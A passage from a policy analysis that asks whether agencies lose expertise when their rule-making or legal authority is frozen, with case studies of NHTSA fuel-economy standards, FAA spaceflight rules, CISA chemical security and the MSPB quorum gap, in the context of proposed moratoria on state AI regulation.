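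Nielson, a law professor, wants to reform agencies rather than destroy them, and he does not discuss freezes. Applied to a freeze, his argument implies that headcounts and years of service overstate what an agency could do, and therefore what it loses. It doesn't follow that the loss is zero, because an agency with poor judgment will probably do worse with no engineers than with good ones.

Another reason to expect a small loss is that knowledge of a fast-moving field soon goes out of date. The Reason Foundation's *A moratorium on state laws targeting AI would safeguard innovation* makes this argument about rules. It holds that nobody can yet foresee AI's path and that state bills mostly address guesses about future systems. A rule based on a wrong guess could steer the technology in a worse direction, and people might never find out what they had missed. The same uncertainty applies to expertise,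 since an official who has mastered today's systems might know little about those built three years from now.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 30 per cent of an agency's knowledge goes out of date each year. Under the simple equation for a frozen agency's expertise, an agency that loses no staff has 34 per cent of its original expertise after three years, and one that loses 15 per cent of its staff a year has 17 per cent. The departures reduce expertise by about 18 percentage points, compared with 39 if knowledge never went out of date. Departures therefore matter less in a fast-moving field. But an agency free to keep learning might have stayed close to 100 per cent if it could train people quickly enough, so the faster knowledge ages, the further a frozen agency falls behind a working one, even if it keeps all its staff.

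An idle office also costs money and may look for something to do. R Street complains that the Biden administration encouraged agencies to consider expanding their regulatory ambitions towards AI although Congress had not authorised it. Nielson similarly argues that agencies can use old laws to write new rules that the present Congress would never pass. Kevin Kosar of R Street thinks that an agency without an expiry date is almost impossible to close (Job Creators Network's *The Sun needs to set on government overreach* abridges his article).

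### Making programmes earn their renewal

Sunset provisions appeal to people with these worries because they force a decision about whether a programme should continue. On this view, if nobody can justify the programme when it is due to expire, its capacity was not worth keeping.

Texas has put its agencies through sunset reviews since 1977. The Texas Sunset Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* reports 603 reviews, which led the legislature to abolish 42 agencies and programmes outright and to merge or transfer another 54. About 7 per cent of reviews therefore ended in outright abolition. The commission credits the process with $1.1 billion in savings and extra revenue since 1985, or $17 for every dollar spent on the commission. That total includes about $135 million that the commission expects from the 2025 session over the next five years. Texas has also dropped licences for low-risk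 occupations such as cemetery brokers and guard-dog trainers, where losing the capacity to regulate probably matters little.

The National Taxpayers Union's *Reform Legislation Would Help Sunset Outdated Federal Programs* calls for Congress to copy the idea. It supports a bill that would have a 13-member commission review every federal agency at least once every 12 years, and would abolish any agency that Congress did not then vote to keep.

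The evidence that sunsets improve government is mixed. *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, by Ryan Quandt for the Archbridge Institute, describes his study with Tanner Jones of about 60 years of state data. On average, adopting a sunset law was associated with a 27 per cent rise in real GDP per head within ten years. That seems too much for a review procedure to achieve, and the estimate shrinks considerably when they leave out states without a good comparison. Some groups of states show negative effects. The pattern over time seems more informative. Gains fade after about five years, which fits a one-off clear-out of weak programmes before agencies learn how to pass their reviews. Quandt concludes that sunsets work only if the threat of expiry is credible.

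However, by Gailmard and Patty's reasoning, a deadline strict enough to frighten a bad agency may also discourage the staff of a good one from becoming experts. Supporters can answer that a good agency should expect renewal, but that depends on the legislature voting on time and on the merits, which Congress did not do for the chemical security programme. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2006) raised a similar objection to an earlier federal bill, under which an agency would have disappeared a year after its review, presumably along with its programmes and rules, unless Congress acted.

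### One national regulator or fifty state ones

If AI specialists are scarce, spreading them over fifty states may leave every office with too few to be useful. The Reason essay includes this argument in its case for a single national framework.

Texas has tried pooling on a smaller scale, with mixed results. It merged four licensing bodies for psychologists, counsellors and similar professions into one council after reviews found backlogs of applications and complaints. But another department had been taking over new and troubled programmes for decades, and by 2020–21 it was so stretched that reviewers doubted it could take on more without harming its service. In 2025 the legislature gave the department the state lottery and charitable bingo as well.

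Supporters of an AI moratorium also disagree about whether the single strong regulator should exist. Reason wants Congress to use the pause to develop a national framework. R Street wants the moratorium to block any new general-purpose AI regulator or licensing scheme. Frazier and Thierer cite 1990s laws on telecoms and internet taxes, in which Congress overrode the states without creating a new federal regime. Preemption of that kind would stop states from building expertise, and no other regulator would build it instead. The National Civic League's *The Invisible Architects* argues instead that states and communities have to sustain their own expertise as federal expertise erodes.

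The small-loss view would be wrong if the offices it dismisses did useful work that no one else took over, or if a danger arrived faster than a government could hire people to deal with it. Critics focus most on timing. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing AI that could transform society, argues that institutions take so long to build that governments which wait for uncertainty to clear may have too little time to prepare. The former head of the FAA's space office roughly estimated that rules would arrive in ten years if the agency waited five years to start writing them and took another five to finish. He also expects that a catastrophic accident would bring a rush to regulate. Someone who fears hasty, badly designed rules therefore has a reason to want capable rule-writers in place before the accident.

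### Where the three views part

| Point in dispute | Capacity decays | Capacity survives | Little is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do staff leave when only authority goes? | Yes, often the most capable first, and others stop learning | Few do, while pay, mission and other duties continue | Some may, at little cost to the public |
| Can an agency fill gaps in its data? | Only partly, since nobody can go back and inspect past conditions | Largely, from company records and outside researchers | Old data on a changing product is worth little |
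| How long does rebuilding take? | Many years, with few experienced staff left to teach | Not long, if funding has been steady | Starting afresh may be better than restoring the old office |
| Does the delay do harm? | Yes, when a danger arrives before the agency recovers | Not much, since the agency can restart quickly | Less than premature or mistaken rules would |
| Does AI differ? | It is worse, because industry competes for the same specialists | Existing agencies and general laws keep people in practice | There is less expertise to lose, and it dates faster |

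Of these points, harm from delay is probably the hardest to measure, because measuring it means estimating what the regulator would have prevented if it had been free to act. The disagreement about AI also depends on when people expect serious dangers to arrive. Someone who thinks they are decades away may accept a five-year rebuild in exchange for better rules, but someone who expects them within a few years cannot.

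## Does capacity fade when only rule-making is barred? Car fuel economy and human spaceflight

Two American freezes on rule-making, the six-year fuel-economy rider at NHTSA and the spaceflight learning period at the FAA, come close to a clean test of whether losing authority weakens a regulator by itself. Neither cut the agency's budget or took away its other duties. NHTSA had been setting fuel-economy standards for light trucks since the 1979 model year and had skill to lose, while the FAA had never regulated the safety of space passengers.

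### A one-year freeze that lasted six

The law requires NHTSA to set each year's light-truck standard at least 18 months before the model year begins, at the highest level that manufacturers can feasibly reach. In April 1994 the agency announced that it might set standards for as many as nine model years at once, instead of the usual one or two. Representative Tom DeLay feared a sharp increase and sponsored the rider that stopped it. He told the House the rider was a "1-year freeze", according to GAO's *Light Truck Average Fuel Economy Standard for Model Year 1998* (1996). Congress renewed the rider five times.

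NHTSA may have stopped more work than it had to. In January 1996 it published a preliminary economic evaluation with its proposal for the 1998 model year. It then dropped the analysis, reasoning that Congress had left it only one lawful standard, 20.7 miles per gallon. GAO's lawyers thought this a defensible reading of the rider, but they questioned whether NHTSA had to abandon the analysis. They noted that the rider might have allowed a lower standard if the analysis had supported one. From the 2000 model year on, the agency repeated the standard without first publishing a proposal (NHTSA 2003), so it also gave up a regular chance to hear from manufacturers and the public.

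The rider applied only to the Transportation Department's money, so the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) kept testing vehicles and calculating each manufacturer's average. NHTSA also analyzed in 1997 how a vehicle's size affects safety, which is one of the main points of dispute in fuel-economy policy. The information that stopped arriving was about what manufacturers planned to build, which fuel-saving technologies they meant to use, and what they could achieve with them.

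### A rule without analysis

For the 2004 model year, NHTSA did not have the confidential company plans it would normally have used to check manufacturers' statements, so it had to take the word of General Motors, Ford and DaimlerChrysler that they could do no better than 20.7 miles per gallon. According to the Federal Register, the consumer group Public Citizen pointed out that Ford had promised in 2000 to make its sport utility vehicles 25 per cent more economical by 2005, and that the other two had echoed the pledge. None of the three mentioned the pledges in their comments. General Motors predicted that its trucks would fall short of 20.7 without the credits it earned for vehicles that can run on a second fuel, but it gave no figure and no reasons.

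NHTSA also had to judge what the industry could afford. It would normally look closely at the large manufacturers, but it could not tell which of them was the least capable. It concluded that 20.7 miles per gallon was affordable because the three companies, which together held over 80 per cent of the market, had not objected. GAO's *Light Truck Average Fuel Economy Standard, Model Year 2004* (2002) confirmed that NHTSA prepared no separate economic analysis of the rule. GAO still found that the agency had complied with the procedural requirements, so the law did not prevent a regulator from issuing a major rule with this little analysis.

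The country probably burned little extra fuel because of the lost data. NHTSA estimated that a manufacturer needs at least 30 to 36 months to bring a proven technology into production, and the 2004 model year was only 18 months away. Public Citizen asked for 21.5 miles per gallon or, failing that, 20.9, which is 0.2 above the standard NHTSA chose. The ban itself kept the standards unchanged for 1998 to 2003, so lost capacity could have affected only the 2004 standard, and even a well-informed agency might not have been able to raise that one much.

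### Fifteen months to a full rule

When Congress renewed the rider for the last time, in October 2000, it also began to prepare for the end of the ban by directing NHTSA to fund a study of the standards by the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government on scientific questions. The Academy's committee took five months and reported in July 2001. It found that existing technologies could greatly improve the fuel economy of cars and trucks within 15 years, and it suggested a new structure for the standards. NHTSA could not learn from the study what each company planned to build, so the study was of little help with the 2004 rule but much more useful for later ones.

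In February 2002, before it had finished the 2004 rule, NHTSA asked manufacturers for their plans for the 2005 to 2010 model years. That year, according to NHTSA, its staff also began building a computer model of the costs and effects of possible standards with the Volpe Center, the Transportation Department's research centre. In December 2002, two days short of a year after the ban ended, the agency proposed new truck standards. It adopted them in spring 2003, at 21.0 miles per gallon for 2005, 21.6 for 2006 and 22.2 for 2007.

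This first full rule was neither slow nor unusually weak, which suggests that the loss of authority had not badly damaged NHTSA. The plan of April 1994 had not led to a proposal by the time Congress passed the rider 19 months later, but in 2002 the agency went from requesting data to proposing a rule in ten months. The final rule came about 15 months after the ban ended, and NHTSA officials later told GAO that other recent fuel-economy rules had taken at least 14 months. The increases were modest, but the 2003 rule raised the truck standard by 1.5 miles per gallon over three model years, compared with only 0.7 in the ten model years before 1996.

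These comparisons are rough because the 1994 plan covered more years, and because how far a standard rises depends on politics as well as on the quality of the analysis. Still, the agency could write a rule after six years without the authority to do so.

In April 2006 NHTSA took on the harder task of changing how the truck standard works. Under the old system, each company had to meet a single average for all its trucks, which it could do by selling more small ones. The Academy's committee, with two members dissenting, had estimated that smaller and lighter vehicles, some of them built to meet the standards, probably caused 1,300 to 2,600 extra traffic deaths in 1993. The new system sets a target for each truck according to its "footprint", the distance between its axles multiplied by the average width between its wheels. Smaller trucks face tougher targets, so a company gains much less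 by shrinking its vehicles. NHTSA had considered using weight instead, but chose size after receiving more than 45,000 comments. It also changed its assumptions about how quickly companies could add new technology.

Critics thought the analysis fell short. Claybrook (2006), in *Testimony of Joan Claybrook*, told a Senate committee that NHTSA had never modelled how manufacturers would choose among the options the rule gave them. She expected some to make their trucks bigger to qualify for easier targets. Claybrook had run NHTSA from 1977 to 1981 and by then headed Public Citizen, which wanted much higher standards. But other experts also questioned the modelling in 2006, particularly some of its data, and NHTSA improved the model for later rules. The agency was able to issue rules quickly again before its analysis was rigorous again, so the time to the first rule is an incomplete measure of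 its recovery.

### Who was left to do the work

GAO's *Vehicle Fuel Economy* (2007) judged that NHTSA generally had the capabilities to reform the standards, and could act quickly if Congress let it redesign the car standards too. One automotive organisation told GAO that NHTSA had handled its confidential data properly and produced science-based results, so working relations with the industry seem to have survived. But much of the capacity GAO described came from outside NHTSA's staff. The Academy's study was the basis for much of the 2006 rule, and the Volpe Center maintained the model. The Center lists itself as having supported every fuel-economy rule since the one for 2005 to 2007.

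Some experts told GAO that NHTSA had lost staff since the 1990s, and that the ban might be the reason. Three years later, in GAO's *Vehicle Fuel Economy* (2010), NHTSA itself said that it had lost expert staff because of the ban and had not begun to hire additional automotive engineers until summer 2009. NHTSA had some interest in blaming Congress for its shortage of engineers, but it was also in the best position to know why people had left.

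Neither account gives a number. Claybrook's testimony comes closest. She wanted Congress to give the programme at least $30 million and twenty staff, which suggests that it had fewer than twenty in 2006. She said it had $10 million in 1977, or about $30 million in 2006 prices. Part of the decline probably came before the ban. In the Volpe Center's *Volpe Engineer Kevin Green Receives Prestigious SAE Award* (2013), Green recalls that in the 1970s and 1980s Volpe and NHTSA "both had very large teams working on fuel economy". Without a figure for 1995, there is no way to tell how much of the loss the ban caused.

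After the six-year ban ended, NHTSA went another seven and a half years without adding an automotive engineer, though no law prevented it from hiring one. In 2007 its officials told GAO that they needed one more person, with expertise in engineering and computer modelling, and they had asked for staff and money in the fiscal 2008 budget. Even if the ban weakened the office, much of the shortage in 2009 must come from later decisions about money and priorities. The ban could have contributed to those decisions, since an office without experts also lacks people to make the case for hiring them, but neither of GAO's reports gives evidence for this.

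Green's career supports the idea that related work helps people keep their skills. He joined Volpe in 1995, the year the ban began, after doing emissions research at EPA. He led the department's first detailed studies of possible climate-change policies and wrote about transport fuels and vehicles in the late 1990s. He later guided the development of the fuel-economy model. None of this work required NHTSA to be free to change a standard. But this is one career, at a research centre with many other clients, and engineers inside NHTSA's small fuel-economy office may have had fewer ways to stay in practice.

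### The agency next door

EPA offers a rough comparison, because it also employed automotive engineers and Congress had not frozen its work on vehicles. In 2009 EPA and NHTSA wrote joint standards for the 2012 to 2016 model years, with EPA regulating greenhouse gases and NHTSA fuel economy. EPA contributed three peer-reviewed studies. Two of them, on what fuel-saving technologies cost to make and how well they work together, cost about $1 million each. NHTSA contributed research on oil imports and on how much more people drive when driving becomes cheaper, but it had done no recent safety research for the new standards, even though safety was its speciality. GAO attributed the gap to the agencies' recent resources, and cited the ban.

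Comparing NHTSA with EPA exaggerates the ban's effect, because EPA would probably have known more even if Congress had never imposed it. EPA has had a vehicle laboratory since 1971 and expanded its research there in the early 1990s, before the ban began. GAO also points out that NHTSA is mainly a safety agency and could not be expected to match EPA's knowledge of engines.

EPA's help reduced the harm from NHTSA's weakness. The two agencies ran separate computer models using largely the same data and got similar results, which gave some assurance that neither had made a serious mistake. They expected to finish the rulemaking in under 11 months, less time than NHTSA's recent rules had taken. A government can manage when one agency lacks expertise if another has kept its own.

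### Data that went on ageing

NHTSA gathered new data on trucks within a year of the end of the ban, but took far longer to do so for cars. More than four and a half years after the ban ended, the agency told Congress in its *Study of Feasibility and Effects of Reducing Use of Fuel for Automobiles* (2006) that it could not precisely estimate how much fuel tighter car standards would save, because it lacked data on cars and on manufacturers' plans for them. NHTSA had chosen to begin with trucks, partly because it had the legal power to redesign only the truck standards and did not want to raise the old car standard, which it thought encouraged unsafe designs. The ban therefore explains only part of why the car standard stayed at 27.5 miles per gallon from the 1990 model year through 2010.

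By 2007 NHTSA officials feared that the technology assumptions in the Academy's 2002 study were going out of date, so they commissioned an update. The new committee first met in public that September and expected to finish by spring 2008. It had still not published in February 2010, too late for the joint proposal. Meanwhile a consulting firm that NHTSA had hired in 2008 rechecked some costs. The 2002 study had put the cost to manufacturers of tyres that roll more easily at $14 to $56, and the consultants put it at $6 to $9. NHTSA had relied on outside studies in its first years back at work, but it could not make the Academy deliver the next one in time.

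### A skill the FAA has had little chance to build

The spaceflight moratorium was first due to end in 2012, but Congress has since extended it to January 2028. Few commercial flights carried people for most of that time, so even an agency with full powers would have had little experience by 2020. American companies made one such flight in 2020 and 12 in 2023, about a tenth of all their commercial space operations in 2023, according to GAO's *Commercial Space Transportation* (2024).

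The FAA's Office of Commercial Space Transportation does regulate some things that affect passengers. Rules from 2006 require companies to train their crews, detect smoke, put out cabin fires and monitor the air, or to show that another method is equally safe. These rules are meant to protect people on the ground, who would be in danger if a crew collapsed or lost control. But they still involve the office more in life support than its former head suggested when he argued that it did not regulate life-support systems.

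How much practice the office gets from these rules depends on the spacecraft. Blue Origin's New Shepard flies itself, so the FAA decided that the requirements for crew training and qualifications did not apply. For SpaceX's first crewed flight, in 2020, the FAA mainly reviewed information the company had already sent to NASA, which has its own safety standards for the astronauts it sends to the International Space Station. FAA staff learned something from this, but NASA had already done much of the difficult work of deciding what was safe enough for the people on board. Still, the office has to decide whether each company's method satisfies rules that deliberately allow different designs, and rules for occupants would require similar judgement.

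In September 2023, about 80 people in the office evaluated licences and carried out inspections, and 16 of them handled flights with people aboard. Eight of the 16 had previously worked on human spaceflight safety at NASA or elsewhere. Officials said they needed more people who knew about crew training, cabin environments and life support, but told GAO they could not hire staff for duties the office had no legal authority to perform, including regulating the safety of people on board. They also found it hard to say which specialists they would need without knowing what future rules would cover or when the moratorium would end.

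The office partly worked around this by creating ten posts that combined oversight under the existing rules with preparation for new ones. By February 2024 it had filled five and had a candidate for a sixth. It had too few good applicants for the other four, which were specialist jobs. At least two of the new posts went to people with no experience of human spaceflight, who would learn by shadowing colleagues. Training someone to evaluate licence applications for flights carrying people can take up to two years, and it takes experienced staff away from licensing work.

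The moratorium only partly explains why the office is short of people. The office had fewer staff than Congress had authorised in eight of the nine years before GAO's report, and it competes with space companies for the same small pool of candidates. Two of its inspectors had recently left for private firms. The FAA's aviation safety office, which is under no moratorium, has had similar trouble hiring inspectors and engineers. The moratorium adds a legal obstacle to hiring specialists in occupant safety and removes the strongest argument for giving them scarce posts.

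### Preparing for an end that keeps moving

The FAA may still prepare for new rules, and the pace of that work has closely followed the moratorium's end date. In 2014, a year before the moratorium was due to expire, the office published recommended practices for keeping people on board safe. It had written them with NASA and an industry committee, partly as a starting point for future rules. Congress then extended the moratorium, and the next edition did not appear until 2023. Officials blamed the delay on the extension and a lack of staff, among other things. They told GAO that they give priority to work the office currently has authority to do, and that the staff assigned to update the guidance also had licences to evaluate.

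Activity picked up again as the next end date approached. In September 2021 the office set up a group to identify priorities for human spaceflight. A year later it said it would focus on new guidance, technical standards and a committee to advise on future rules. Gailmard and Patty's model implies this pattern, but ordinary management would also produce it, since any understaffed office puts off work it may never use.

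Technical standards suffered most. In 2015 Congress told the FAA to help industry write voluntary standards, and in 2016 the standards organisation ASTM International formed a committee to lead the work. Until October 2023 the committee had published only one new standard specifically to protect people on board. It published three more standards that October and November. Three of the companies GAO interviewed said the FAA had taken little part in the meetings, and one of them thought the reason was limited resources and limited experience of human spaceflight. An FAA advisory committee had found that companies made little use of the published standards, but the FAA did not collect its own figures on their use.

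The FAA still paid for research during the moratorium. Between 2010 and 2021 an FAA-funded centre spent about $14.2 million on commercial spaceflight research, including about $2.1 million on the safety of people aboard, which covered work on medical kits and on collecting health data from passengers and crew. Funding for the centre ended in 2022. The FAA planned a successor programme but put it on hold for lack of staff, and early in 2024 it had just hired two people whose work would include supporting the research.

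### How ready was the FAA?

By 2023 the office had made more progress. Its new edition of the recommended practices drew heavily on NASA's experience, filled gaps in the first version, and gave examples of how companies might meet future rules. The advisory committee on rules, co-chaired by the FAA and industry, set up groups on safety, medicine and types of regulation. The FAA asked the committee to recommend a framework and estimate the framework's costs within a year of the committee's first meeting. In 2023 RAND opposed further extensions in an assessment the FAA had commissioned, and the FAA said that it was ready.

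This is good evidence that an agency can prepare under a moratorium, but weaker evidence that the FAA was ready to regulate. The guidance is voluntary and did not have to survive a court challenge. The committee's advice came largely from the companies that the rules would bind, and the FAA was still trying to hire the people it would need to check the committee's cost estimates. The office could have been ready to start writing rules in 2023 without being ready to enforce them.

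NASA's help has limits too. It has long experience protecting astronauts, and its standards suited SpaceX's capsule well because the capsule carries NASA astronauts to orbit. Other companies sell brief trips to the edge of space or plan to carry passengers into the stratosphere by balloon. NASA can advise on the medical risks, but its space station standards may fit these vehicles poorly. The FAA would have to decide for itself how safe a short tourist flight should be.

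### Skill that decayed and skill that never formed

The two agencies' gaps had different causes and call for different remedies.

| Gap | Kind of loss | How strongly it points to the freeze | What filled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's data on manufacturers' plans | A data flow that stopped | Strongly, though NHTSA may have read the ban too broadly | A request to companies, within a year for trucks |
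| NHTSA's fuel-economy engineers | Decay | Partly; teams had probably been shrinking already, and hiring did not resume for years afterwards | Volpe, the Academy and EPA |
| NHTSA's estimates of technology costs | Obsolescence | Weakly; they went on ageing after the ban | New studies, some of them late |
| FAA specialists in occupant safety | Growth that never happened | Fairly strongly, though pay and competition also matter | NASA, and recruitment from 2023 |
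| FAA's knowledge of which safety standards companies use | Data never collected | Weakly; the moratorium bars rules, not voluntary surveys | Nothing by early 2024 |

NHTSA lost capacity, but most of what it lost could be replaced, because other public bodies held much of the missing knowledge and the agency still knew how to write fuel-economy rules, having done so for nearly two decades. Judging by how quickly it set truck standards, it recovered in little more than a year. Its in-house engineering staff took until at least 2009 to recover, though the ban cannot account for all of that delay.

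The FAA's case does not show that capacity decayed. According to GAO, the office had more expertise in human spaceflight in 2024 than a few years earlier, largely because it was recruiting and more people were flying. Some of the growth it missed could not have happened before 2020 anyway, for lack of flights. The strongest evidence against the moratorium therefore comes from the years since, when the flights had begun but the office still could not hire specialists solely to regulate the safety of the people on board.

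In December 2026 the moratorium had about 13 months left. Someone who joined the office that month and needed the full two years of training would be ready in December 2028, 11 months after the ban is due to end. Congress could close that gap by extending the moratorium again, but another extension would probably give the office little reason to hire early, as the last ones did.

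## What happens when legal authority lapses? Chemical security and a board without a quorum

NHTSA and the FAA continued most of their regular work while Congress barred them from writing one kind of rule. Two other US bodies lost the legal power to do their main job while their staff were still in place. CISA could no longer oversee security at chemical plants once the CFATS programme expired in July 2023. The Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), which decides appeals by federal employees against dismissal and other penalties, could not issue final rulings from January 2017 to March 2022 because it had too few members. The MSPB does not regulate an industry, so its experience can show how staff and files fare during a freeze, but not whether a regulator can keep up with a changing technology.

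### What stopped in July 2023

Under CFATS, plants that held more than a set amount of certain dangerous chemicals had to report them to CISA through an online tool. CISA screened more than 40,000 plants and classed some 3,300 as high-risk, a figure from its lapse notice, quoted in Bulk Transporter's *Congress allows Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards to expire*. Those plants had to write security plans that met 18 standards, on matters from fences to cyber security, and CISA aimed to inspect each plant every two years.

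All of this stopped when the programme expired. Four months later, Murray (2023), then CISA's associate director for chemical security, described the losses in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty*. CISA had been making about 160 inspections a month, finding security gaps in more than a third of them, and checking about 9,000 names a month against the government's terrorist watchlist. It no longer had an accurate national picture of where the chemicals were, and it estimated that at least 200 more plants had acquired them since July. The lapse also halted work on tougher security standards. CISA would have suffered these losses even if no inspector had resigned or lost any skill.

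Companies can run their own background checks, but only the government can search the watchlist. Over the life of the vetting scheme, CISA checked about 500,000 people and found 13 who were on the list. That rate implies about one match every four months at 9,000 names a month, or one every seven months if the matches are averaged over the seven and a half years the scheme ran. On these rough figures, CISA would have found between six and nine more people by December 2026. Being on the watchlist does not prove that a person planned an attack.

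### The case against renewal

Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked the fast-track vote that would have renewed CFATS in time. He predicted that "nobody will notice", according to Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse*. He said companies had had 20 years to secure their sites and would not now tear down their fences. He also argued that the rules favoured big companies over small ones, and that much of the programme duplicated other agencies' work.

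Paul had some support for the last point. A 2021 GAO review, described by the Congressional Research Service, compared CFATS with eight other federal programmes and found some duplicate requirements in six of them. But the duplication affected only certain plants, and GAO also found that exemptions from CFATS might leave others without adequate oversight. The complaint about burdens on small companies is harder to accept, since trade groups representing companies of all sizes had asked Congress to renew the programme.

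Paul is probably right about the fences, but CISA's inspectors had also been finding problems that a company can easily overlook, such as alarm systems that nobody monitored, badly labelled chemicals and missing background checks. No one knows whether these have become more common. CISA can no longer inspect plants to find out, and as of June 2026 it had not assessed the effects of the lapse, according to GAO's *Chemical Security*, published that September. The six companies and three trade associations that GAO interviewed named the end of watchlist checks as the most significant security challenge since the lapse.

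### Inspectors, records and ChemLock, 2023 to 2026

On the day the programme expired, CISA told its roughly 100 chemical inspectors that they could not process reports or deal with emails about CFATS. They kept their jobs and moved to ChemLock, a voluntary scheme that CISA had started as a pilot in 2021 to offer free site assessments, exercises and training to any plant with dangerous chemicals. Inspectors could still practise some of their skills, but only at plants that invited them. Jesse LeGros, an inspector and union official, was not sure that they would all keep their jobs if Congress failed to act within a few months.

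At the end of September 2024, 14 months into the lapse, GAO found that CISA had 214 people working directly on chemical security, a wider group than the inspectors. They filled 96 per cent of the authorised posts. CISA also expanded ChemLock after CFATS expired. In February 2025 it completed a draft assessment of the risks to the chemical industry, its first documented one since 2015, using its CFATS data and its own specialists. The office could therefore still do demanding analytical work a year and a half after losing its powers.

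By the end of September 2025 only 52 people remained, filling a quarter of the authorised posts. The Trump administration had been shrinking the federal workforce since January, partly by offering employees paid leave if they agreed to resign. CISA officials told GAO that those who left included experienced staff with specialist knowledge of chemical security.

The administration also wanted to cut the positions themselves. In July 2025 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent, published a budget document that proposed cutting $40 million and 178 full-time positions and eliminating ChemLock. The passage, quoted in Chemical Facility Security News' *Reader Comment* (2026), a post on a specialist blog, gives as reasons the expiry of CFATS and delay in a separate programme on ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that can also be used to make explosives. The blogger had hoped that ChemLock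 would take over some of the work of CFATS. He expected Congress to continue some chemical-security funding through a stopgap spending law, but thought DHS would divert most of it to other uses.

CISA still offered training and guidance through ChemLock in 2026, but it had ended most on-site assessments and no longer sent inspectors to support individual plants. The draft risk assessment remained unpublished while the White House reviewed the policy that had required it.

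The records had deteriorated too. GAO asked for the CFATS data on inspections and violations, and found that CISA no longer kept them in a reliable or easily reviewed form. CISA had little use for the old data once it could not add to them. The agency may still hold much of the information, but a revived programme could not simply resume where the old one stopped.

Companies told GAO that their trust in CISA had eroded because they had lost their long-standing contacts there. One company recalled a fire that spread from an illegal campfire to its fence. Its CISA contact had quickly brought together police, firefighters, a hazardous-materials team, social services and the railway that owned the neighbouring land, and the company said it would not have known whom to call. These interviews cover only a few companies, but they suggest that the damage came from the 2025 staff cuts. Good working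 relations seem to have lasted for more than a year after CISA lost its authority.

### Did expertise erode?

The Congressional Research Service reported an early warning that expertise might erode, and at CISA it largely has. The agency lost three-quarters of its chemical-security staff within a year and can no longer do much of the work they did.

The timing suggests that the workforce cuts were the direct cause. If losing authority had been enough to drive people away, many posts should have been empty by September 2024. The lapse may still have made the later cuts deeper, because DHS could say the unit had lost its purpose. But President Trump had proposed abolishing CFATS in 2020, when the programme was in force, so his administration might have cut it anyway.

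GAO's staffing figures don't rule out a loss of expertise. Specialists could have left before 2025 and been replaced, which would not have changed the total. People can also lose skill while still in post, as Gailmard and Patty's model implies, and nobody tested the inspectors. The completed risk assessment suggests that some expertise remained, though analysing old data takes different skills from inspecting a plant.

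The warning about industry concerned the people inside companies who knew how to meet the CFATS standards. It remains untested because there is no count of how many have since moved to other work.

CISA still has some choice about what to do without its old powers. GAO recommended that it find a way for companies to have staff vetted voluntarily, and noted that the old scheme had cost only about $500,000 a year. DHS rejected the recommendation in August 2026, citing privacy, legal and resource problems, though CISA had not formally assessed whether existing law would allow a voluntary scheme. The loss of authority created the gap in vetting, and the department's decision has helped prolong it.

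### The board that could not vote

The MSPB has up to three members, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, and needs two of them to decide a case. Its administrative judges in regional offices hear an employee's appeal and issue an initial decision, and either side may then ask the members in Washington to review it.

The first stage continued without a quorum because the judges already had delegated authority to decide cases. Initial appeals averaged between 102 and 105 days in each fiscal year from 2018 to 2021, against a target of 120, according to MSPB's *Annual Performance Report for FY 2021* (2022). At headquarters, lawyers kept studying petitions and drafting decisions for future members to consider. Federal News Network reported that during the first year Mark Robbins, the one remaining member, gave his view on 750 cases that the Board still could not decide. From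 March 2019 there were no members at all.

Some of the Board's work did stop. It could not issue the rules needed to carry out changes Congress had made to its powers, or publish full studies of the civil service. It also lost its usual check on its judges, the share of their initial decisions that the members overturned.

### Clearing 3,793 cases

Two new members took office on 4 March 2022 and inherited 3,793 undecided cases. MSPB's *Lack of Quorum and the Inherited Inventory* tracks what happened to those cases.

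| Date | Inherited cases left | Share left | All cases decided since March 2022, including new ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March 2022 | 3,793 | 100% | 0 |
| 31 December 2022 | 3,043 | 80% | 784 |
| 31 August 2023 | 1,913 | 50% | 1,994 |
| 31 March 2024 | 1,284 | 34% | 2,856 |
| 30 September 2024 | 226 | 6% | 4,368 |
| 31 March 2025 | 9 | 0.2% | 4,852 |

The Board needed about three years. A forecast made before the quorum returned, quoted in Tully Legal's *Five Years Without a Quorum*, was about five years.

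The drafts that staff had prepared presumably helped, but they do not fully explain the recovery. The Board decided only about 75 cases a month in its first seven months, when the drafts should have been most useful, but averaged more than 210 a month between November 2023 and September 2024. Government Executive (2024) reported that by then the members were voting electronically on mostly digitised files. They also dealt with the most pressing cases first, encouraged settlements, and issued short orders that gave little explanation. Some of the speed therefore came from leaving out reasons that the parties and later judges might have wanted to read.

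The staff shrank only slowly during the gap. MSPB's *Congressional Budget Justification FY 2027* (2026) lists a workforce of 214 in fiscal 2018 and 198 in 2022, a 7 per cent fall, while the budget stayed at $46.8 million a year until 2021. The agency still showed signs of strain. In its 2022 report, the Board described anecdotal evidence that candidates hesitated to accept jobs because it had no members. New professional staff often took two or three years to become fully effective, and 28 per cent of employees would be eligible to retire by the end of 2023.

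The larger decline in staff came after the quorum returned. The workforce was down to 167 in fiscal 2025 and 159 by April 2026, because hiring was limited and rising pay absorbed a budget that had stopped growing. The Board says that initial appeals began to take longer in 2024 as a result. It had handled them on time during its five years without a quorum.

### Lawful work and its rivals as an explanation

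MSPB lawyers could lawfully do nearly everything except the final step, while CISA's inspectors could neither demand information nor enter a plant uninvited. This difference may explain why the MSPB recovered quickly and CISA now has little to restart with. Evidence from within the MSPB gives this explanation some support. Its researchers could still run surveys and publish short briefs, and in 2021 they launched a government-wide survey in less than half the time the same step had taken in 2016. But their full report on sexual harassment had to wait for new members, and it rested on six-year-old data when it came out (Government Executive, 2022).

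The length of the freeze does not explain the difference, because the MSPB's gap lasted 62 months and the CFATS lapse had lasted only 40 by late November 2026. The nature of the work is a stronger rival explanation. An employee's case from 2018 could still be decided in 2022 because its evidence was on file, but nobody can go back and inspect a chemical plant as it was in 2024. Some of CISA's knowledge would have gone stale even if its staff had been allowed to keep analysing it. This suggests that a freeze on inspection or reporting will usually damage a regulator's capacity more than a freeze on final decisions, whatever work the staff are allowed to do in the meantime.

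The two agencies also had different prospects of being able to act again. The Board's powers remained in law, so it only needed the Senate to confirm members, while CISA needed a new act of Congress. Nearly all of CISA's chemical-security posts were filled in September 2024, which is evidence against the rapid departures that such uncertainty would be expected to cause.

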